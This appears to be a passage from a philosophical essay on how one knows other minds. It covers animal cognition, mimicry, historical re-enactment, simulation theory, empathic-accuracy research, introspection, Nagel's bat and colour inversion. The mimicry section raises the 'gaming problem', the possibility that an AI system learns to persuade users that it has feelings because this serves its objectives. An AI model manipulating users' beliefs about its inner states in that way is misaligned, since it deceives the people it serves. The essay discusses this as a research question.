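Povinelli is right that some behavioural rule can account for each result, but a result supports a theory that predicted it more than it supports a rule written afterwards. The idea that apes know what others can see predicted success in several quite different tests, while the sceptics have had to keep revising their rule. Even under the revised rule, an ape learns from its own viewpoint which barriers block a view and applies this to someone standing elsewhere, so it has most of what is useful in the concept of seeing. No current experiment seems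 able to show whether the ape also thinks of seeing as something that happens in a mind.

### Mimicry

A sign of a mental state can also lose its value as evidence because something produces it whether or not the state is present. According to Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023), researchers at Imperial College London built simulators that show lifelike expressions of pain so that doctors can practise on them. These expressions are not evidence of pain, because simple rules that turn inputs into outputs fully explain them.

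Suppose, using invented figures, that an animal with no human contact would make a certain complaint with probability 0.5 if it were in pain and 0.01 if it were not. The complaint would have a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of pain. If someone trained a parrot to make the same complaint every few minutes, the probability might be 0.9 whether or not the bird was in pain, and the ratio would fall to 1. The parrot's other behaviour, such as guarding an injured wing, would be as informative as before.

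The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews apply this reasoning to AI. As YFile (2023) explains, scientists look for pain in animals by checking whether they nurse wounds, change their priorities and value pain relief. A language model can describe all of these because it has learned from human descriptions of them. In an essay quoted by LSE (2023), Birch and Andrews add that convincing users that it has feelings could serve many objectives an AI system might have, even if it felt nothing. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* calls this the *gaming problem*: the usual signs may appear because the system is sentient, or because it has learned what persuades people. The Ethics Blog (2025) concludes that behavioural signs cannot count as evidence of experience in such systems. That is too strong as a general rule, because training gives reason to discount only the signs that it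 would produce even in a system without feelings.

The strongest reply is that mimicry removes evidence for feelings without providing evidence against them. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* points out that chatbots might be conscious even if people attribute consciousness to them for bad reasons. People also learn to talk about pain by copying others, and nobody concludes that they feel none. No look-up table could hold a language model's conversations, so something inside the model must generate its descriptions, but its behaviour does not show whether that process involves any feeling. Birch proposes looking for signs in a system's architecture, which are harder to fake, but researchers do not yet agree on the theory of consciousness needed to choose the right ones. Birch also worked on a test, described by Scientific American, that avoids asking models about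 their feelings. It draws on research in which hermit crabs abandoned their shells if electric shocks became strong enough. A language model's training data may include such trade-offs too, so the test reduces the gaming problem without removing it.

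## Recovering another's point of view

Ruth may be certain that Omar has a mind and still have little idea how things look to him. She might want to know what he notices and believes, for instance whether he realised the pan was hot. She might also want to know his reasons for picking it up with a bare hand, or what the burn feels like to him.

Ruth can infer some parts of Omar's point of view more easily than others. Beliefs affect actions, so she can often test a guess about what Omar believes by watching what he does next. Reasons are harder to infer because the same action can serve several purposes, but if she understands the problem he faced, she can often see why a particular solution appealed to him. Feelings may be the hardest. If Omar is in pain, Ruth can learn where it hurts, how strong the pain is and which other pains it resembles, but philosophers disagree about whether that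 would leave anything out.

### Re-enacting a past thought

The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood thought that historians understand people by rethinking their thoughts. His main account, *The Idea of History*, appeared in 1946, after his death, and drew on lectures he gave in the 1930s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robin George Collingwood*). He distinguished the outside of an event from its inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was a man leading soldiers over a river, and the inside was his decision to defy the law of the Republic.

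A historian who reads a Roman emperor's edict has to picture the situation as the emperor saw it, consider what else he could have done, and weigh the reasons for and against each option. Collingwood held that a historian who succeeds has the same thought the emperor had, not a copy of it, much as two people who follow a proof in Euclid grasp the same proof. He did not extend this to sensations. Nobody will ever know how the flowers in Epicurus's garden smelled to him, but anyone who reads his arguments can still follow them.

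A reconstruction can make sense and still be wrong, since the historian may find a good reason for an edict that the emperor issued on a whim. Collingwood answered that historians must check their reconstructions against the documents and remains. This is sensible, but it means re-enactment mostly supplies hypotheses, and historians have to use the evidence to choose between them.

Collingwood also saw that a successful plan is easier to recover than a failed one. Historians can work out Nelson's plan at Trafalgar from what his ships did, because he won. Collingwood concluded that nobody would ever know what the defeated French admiral, Villeneuve, had intended. That is too pessimistic if a defeated commander left written orders. Without them, the historian faces the same difficulty as an observer using inverse planning, who can infer a goal from behaviour only by assuming that the agent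 is fairly good at reaching it.

### Simulation and theory

*Simulation theory* applies a similar idea to everyday life. Its supporters think we anticipate how someone will solve a problem by solving it ourselves, adjusting for obvious differences such as skill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*. Ruth imagines having Omar's beliefs and wishes, makes a decision on that basis, and attributes it to him instead of acting on it. The main rival is *theory theory*, which holds that Ruth applies general knowledge about minds, for example that people look for things where they think they left them.

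In an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two men reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. Almost everyone says that the man who missed his flight by five minutes will be more upset. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought people knew this by imagining themselves in each man's place. But they could also know it from a theory of how minds work, which could easily include a rule as simple as "near misses are upsetting".

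Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols proposed a way to tell the two accounts apart. If people use their own minds as models, their predictions should include the quirks of those minds, even ones that no theory mentions. In one experiment, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted over four times as much money to sell it as people who had simply received one. Stich and Nichols argued that most people who hear about the experiment do not expect this result, which counts against simulation. Simulation theorists reply that a brief description doesn't put the listener's mind in the same state as holding the ticket. The reply is fair, but it implies that simulation can fail whenever the imagined situation differs from the real one in a way the simulator doesn't notice.

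### Projection

When people simulate another person's mind, they typically err by leaving their own knowledge and tastes in the model. Psychologists demonstrate this with a story in which Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves the violin to a red container and rearranges the containers. Adults who know where the violin is tend to overestimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red container first.

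Correcting this error does not necessarily make people more accurate, because projection often gives the right answer. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree on 80 per cent of questions about films. If Ruth always assumes that he shares her opinion, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose she projects less by giving the opposite of her own opinion on a quarter of the questions, without knowing which ones they disagree about. She will be right only 65 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2).

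### Twenty-five experiments on imagining another's perspective

Many studies of perspective-taking cannot separate these effects, because researchers choose topics they already know people disagree on, such as a price that a buyer and a seller see differently. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, therefore tested accuracy directly. They first described some of their experiments to 336 people, 68 per cent of whom expected participants to do better if they imagined themselves in the other person's position.

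In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a face or posture, guessing thoughts from photographs of eyes, or trying to spot fake smiles and lies. One group was told to adopt the other person's perspective, as if they were that person, and a control group received no special instructions. In the next nine experiments, participants mostly predicted the opinions and preferences of strangers or of their own partners.

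Perspective-taking reduced the error in the violin story, as expected. But across all 25 experiments it made people slightly less accurate, with an effect of −0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.32 to −0.13). If scores follow a bell curve, about 59 per cent of the control group did better than the average perspective-taker. The effect varied between experiments, and in one test of fake smiles the instructions helped. Eyal and colleagues could not explain why accuracy fell. Telling people to think hard or to mimic the other person's expression made no significant difference.

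The experiments are good evidence that telling people to imagine another's perspective doesn't generally improve their guesses. They don't show that thinking about other people is useless, because the control groups were also trying to work out what somebody thought or felt. Eyal and colleagues point out that a politician who would otherwise forget about the public might benefit from a reminder to consider its point of view.

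Having been through something similar does not reliably help either. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, showed 803 people videos of others describing painful experiences, such as a partner's suspected infidelity. In two preregistered studies (studies with a publicly recorded plan) that used different videos, viewers who had had a similar experience were less accurate about the speaker's emotions. This seems to be partly because the story upset them more. The measure of accuracy was imperfect, though, because in the first study it relied on three speakers who rated their own emotions about a year after the recording.

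### Scoring guesses about thoughts

Research on *empathic accuracy* tests whether observers can follow someone's thoughts from moment to moment. In the method that the psychologist William Ickes developed, researchers film someone in a conversation or an interview. That person then watches the film, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and records what it was. Observers watch the film with the same stops and write down their guesses about what the person was thinking or feeling. Judges compare each guess with the person's record, giving no points if the content is different and full points if it is essentially the same.

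The scores are usually low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* puts them at 25 to 35 per cent of the available points, and adds that accuracy tends to decline over long marriages. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men scored about 20 per cent when inferring their partners' thoughts. In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 American students averaged only 9 per cent when they watched interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East. The thoughts can be very hard to infer. One man, while saying that he did not like to describe himself, was thinking about an idea he had recently had, "don't follow yourself".

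What people say helps observers more than how they look. In earlier experiments that Hodges and Kezer describe, observers who heard only the words did about as well as those who also saw the video. Observers who saw the video but could not make out the words did worse, and even a written transcript was more useful than the pictures alone. In Hodges and Kezer's own study, guesses that stayed closer to what the men were saying were more accurate.

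Relying on stereotypes made the students more accurate, although Hodges and Kezer had predicted the opposite before collecting the data. The stereotypes that other students listed were milder than the researchers had expected, and many were neutral or positive. A stereotype works here as a prior, so it can improve the average guess if it is roughly true of the group, but it gives no information about how one member differs from the rest.

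Empathic accuracy may not be a single skill. In another method, observers turn a dial to track how positive or negative someone feels. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*, cite a study that used both methods and found no correlation between the scores. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, tested 101 people and found that skill at recognising expressions only weakly predicted skill at inferring unspoken thoughts and feelings. According to *A scoping review of empathic accuracy*, which covers 172 studies, methods vary widely and few researchers preregister their plans or share their data.

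People can get better at inferring others' thoughts with practice, especially if they find out what the other person was thinking. In *Learning to Read Minds*, an experiment with 195 adults, those who received such feedback ended up more accurate than those who only practised. The feedback worked because it gave them new information, which telling people to imagine harder does not do.

### Asking

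For their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples. One member of each couple predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements. The control group used whatever strategy they liked.

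| | Average error (points) | Exactly right (of 20) | Predictor's estimate of number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half | 1.15–1.21 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking clearly made predictions more accurate, but the test favoured this method because predictors could ask the same questions they would later have to answer. Those who asked about only half the statements improved on that half and not on the rest. The statements were chosen to be unrelated, so an answer to one gave little information about another. A few questions might reveal more in ordinary life, where a person's opinions tend to be related.

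Perhaps more surprisingly, people who had just heard their partner's opinions were hardly more confident in their predictions than those who had imagined them, and every group greatly overestimated its accuracy. People therefore have little reason to ask, because they can't tell that asking works better.

*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) reports three studies of whether people ask without being told to. In the first, participants predicted how happy someone would be with various divisions of money, and could send that person messages at any time. Only 12 of 46 sent any, and their predictions were no better than those of the other participants. This is a weak test of asking, because the correct answers were averages from 26 other people and the partner was following a script. Asking did improve predictions in the other two studies, on product prices and on attitudes.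 Most people asked something, but only 23 per cent and 12.5 per cent asked thoroughly. Confident people were less likely to ask, and telling participants that asking was the best strategy did not change this.

### What people can report about themselves

Asking people about their states of mind works only if their answers are accurate, and people can be sincerely wrong about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. Sometimes they are unaware of what influenced them, or of their own response, or they are aware of both but don't realise that one affected the other.

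In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. They concluded that both groups relied on the same common-sense theories about what causes what. If so, the shopper explaining a choice is also reasoning backwards from behaviour, and may have the wrong forward model.

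The argument is strong for cases like the stockings but weaker as a general rule. A person's explanation of their own behaviour can match an outsider's guess because both are right. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's later experiments found signs that participants knew something about what had influenced them.

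The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that the reliability of people's reports depends on what they report and when. Someone who thinks aloud while doing a sum can say which numbers they are adding, because those numbers are in their attention at the time. They are much less reliable if a researcher asks afterwards why they chose that method. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats this debate as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. In Hurlburt's own method, a beeper sounds at random moments, and people describe whatever they were experiencing just before the beep, without having to explain it.

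In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn attribute many failures of self-knowledge to much of the mind being inaccessible to consciousness, including parts of perception, personality and attitudes. But Eyal and colleagues argue that for conscious beliefs, emotions and attitudes, people's own reports are still the best predictors of what they will do. The recipient of the email that said only "Fine" would therefore do better to ask "Are you tired?" than "Why did you write so little?", since the colleague may know the answer to the first question but only have a theory about the second.

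Even a report of a present feeling is an imperfect standard. Genzer and colleagues treated people's ratings of their own emotions as the truth when they concluded that observers overestimate them. They acknowledge that the gap between observers' estimates and people's own ratings could also arise if people understated their feelings. They think this is unlikely because people sometimes have reason to exaggerate too, and because the gap appeared in many different settings. This is reasonable, but the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

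### Nagel's bat

Even an honest and well-informed witness might be unable to convey an experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by making sounds and listening to the echoes. A person who imagines having webbed arms, hanging upside down and eating insects learns only what it would be like for a *person* to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

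Nagel's argument is about objectivity as well as the limits of imagination. He pointed out that science becomes more objective by relying less on any particular point of view. A physicist can explain lightning without mentioning how it looks, because lightning is more than its appearance. But an experience essentially involves a point of view, so a description that leaves out the point of view seems to leave out the experience too. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understood how experiences could be physical, but he did not conclude that they are non-physical.

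He also thought that the difficulty came in degrees. People can often take up the point of view of someone sufficiently like themselves, so Ruth is much better placed to take up Omar's point of view than a bat's. Similarity can be deceptive, though. Eyal and colleagues mention sighted people who walk around a room blindfolded to learn what lifelong blindness is like. They learn instead what it is like to lose their sight suddenly.

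One objection to Nagel's argument is that somebody could know a great deal about a bat's experience, such as which echoes it can tell apart and which it finds alike, without being able to imagine it. Nagel partly agreed, and proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of experiences to those who cannot have them, although he expected it to leave something out.

### Inverted colours

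In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the same colour that a marigold produces in another's. Both people would learn to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would sort flowers the same way. If Omar's colours had been inverted like this since birth, and the inversion preserved all the similarities between colours, nothing he said or did would reveal it, because his behaviour would be equally likely with or without the inversion (a likelihood ratio of 1).

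However, most simple inversions would change the similarities between colours. The philosopher C. L. Hardin pointed out that colours are not symmetrical. When yellow gets darker it turns brown, which most people see as a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue. If Omar's yellow and blue were swapped, he might see a single hue getting darker where Ruth saw yellow turn into brown, and his judgements of similarity could reveal the swap.

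Kawakita and colleagues developed a way to look for such differences without using colour names. People rate how similar pairs of colours look, and the researchers turn the ratings into distances, with similar colours close together. A computer then tries to match the colours in one group's data to those in another's, using only the distances. In its simplest form, it looks for the pairing that minimises

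mismatch = sum over all pairs of (distance in group A − distance between their partners in group B)²

Suppose the distances in group A are 2 between red and orange, 5 between orange and blue, and 6 between red and blue. Group B has three unlabelled colours, with distances of 5 between x and y, 2 between y and z, and 6 between x and z. The mismatch is zero only if x is paired with blue, y with orange and z with red. The researchers can then check whether each colour was paired with itself. But if red and orange were both 6 from blue in both groups, swapping them would fit equally well, and no amount of data on these three colours would settle which pairing was right.

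Kawakita and colleagues applied this method to ratings of 93 colours and found that groups of people with typical colour vision could be matched to one another, but not to people with red-green colour deficiency. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, in which they used the same kind of data, gives a matching rate of 7.53 per cent between people with typical colour vision and those with the deficiency, or 7 colours out of 93. Random pairing would match one colour correctly on average.

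An ordinary comparison would have missed much of this difference. If researchers assume that one group's red corresponds to the other's, the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.57, which looks like moderate agreement. The computer has to find the correspondence without that assumption, so it is more sensitive to differences in the detailed pattern.

The results are good evidence that people with typical colour vision share a structure of similarities among colours. They are less informative about any particular person, because the researchers compared groups, and averaging could hide a few unusual members. They also cannot rule out an inversion that preserves every similarity, or a person whose colour experiences are all unlike anyone else's but form the same pattern.

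Kawakita and colleagues also obtained similarity ratings from the language model GPT-4, and these very closely matched the ratings of people with typical colour vision. GPT-4 could have learned from human writing which colours people find similar. If it did not also experience colour, then similarity ratings can match without matching experiences.

### The structuralist reply

*Structuralists* about experience hold that the ratings leave nothing undetermined, provided they accurately reflect relations between real experiences. They think that what it is like to see red consists in how that experience relates to others, such as being more similar to seeing orange than to seeing blue. On this view, if Omar's experiences have exactly the same relations as Ruth's, they are the same experiences, and it makes no sense to ask whether his red is really her green. Matching ratings are evidence of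 matching experiences only if the system has experiences, so GPT-4 is not a counterexample.

In support of this view, suppose that all of Omar's colours changed overnight but kept every similarity between them, and that his memories changed to match. He would notice nothing when he woke up. It is strange to believe in a difference in experience that even the person having the experience could never detect.

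An objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against Bertrand Russell's account of physical knowledge also applies here. Any 93 objects, such as pebbles, can be assigned the same set of distances as the 93 colours, but that doesn't give the pebbles colour experiences. The structuralist can answer that the relations have to be *felt* similarities, but then the account relies on a felt quality that it has not explained in terms of structure.

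Symmetry is another problem, because two colours can have the same place in the pattern and still look different, as red and orange do in the example where they are equally far from blue. A structuralist can reply that the full range of human experience contains no such symmetries, since colours are also linked to warmth, brightness and emotion. That may be true, but it makes the theory depend on a fact about human experience. A creature with a simpler, symmetrical set of colours could still see two different ones, and the structure of its experience would not determine which was which.
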